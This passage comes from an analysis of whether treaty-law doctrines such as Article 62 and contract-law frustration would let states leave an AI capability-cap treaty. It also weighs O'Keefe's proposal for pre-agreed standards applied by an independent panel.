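The treaty cases give this argument little support. O'Keefe himself quotes the legal scholar Detlev Vagts, who wrote in 2004 that nobody had ever successfully asserted the doctrine in court. That is slightly too strong, given the European ruling on Yugoslavia, but a government would still be foolish to sign an AI treaty expecting Article 62 to let it leave. Contract law doesn't help much either. In another of O'Keefe's examples, a shipowner agrees to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for a fixed price. The Suez Canal then closes and the voyage grows from 10,000 miles to 13,000, but the shipowner still has to complete it without extra pay.

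The shipowner at least gets a decision from a judge. Postponing a decision adds stability if somebody impartial will make it, but under most treaties the state that wants to leave decides first, and often nobody can overrule it. Members of an AI treaty would each fear that another was about to defect, and a broad right of release on those terms would make that fear worse.

Posner and Rosenfield's test would also produce different results from Article 62. The United States and China are best placed to hold back an outsider because they could do the most to control the supply of chips. Under the test, they would therefore bear the loss and remain bound, while a small member that could have done nothing might be released. That seems fair, but under Article 62 release does not depend on who could have prevented the change.

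O'Keefe's wider advice is more convincing. He suggests that parties agree in advance on standards for later decisions and, where useful, on an expert or arbitrator to apply them. For example, an AI treaty could raise the cap for every member within 30 days if an independent panel finds that an outsider's model has passed a set capability level. The parties would then not have to argue about what they foresaw when they signed. But a member eager to race might secretly help an outsider pass the test. Finke similarly expects AI developers to work to satisfy whatever conditions a treaty sets for relaxing its limits, regardless of the purpose of those conditions.
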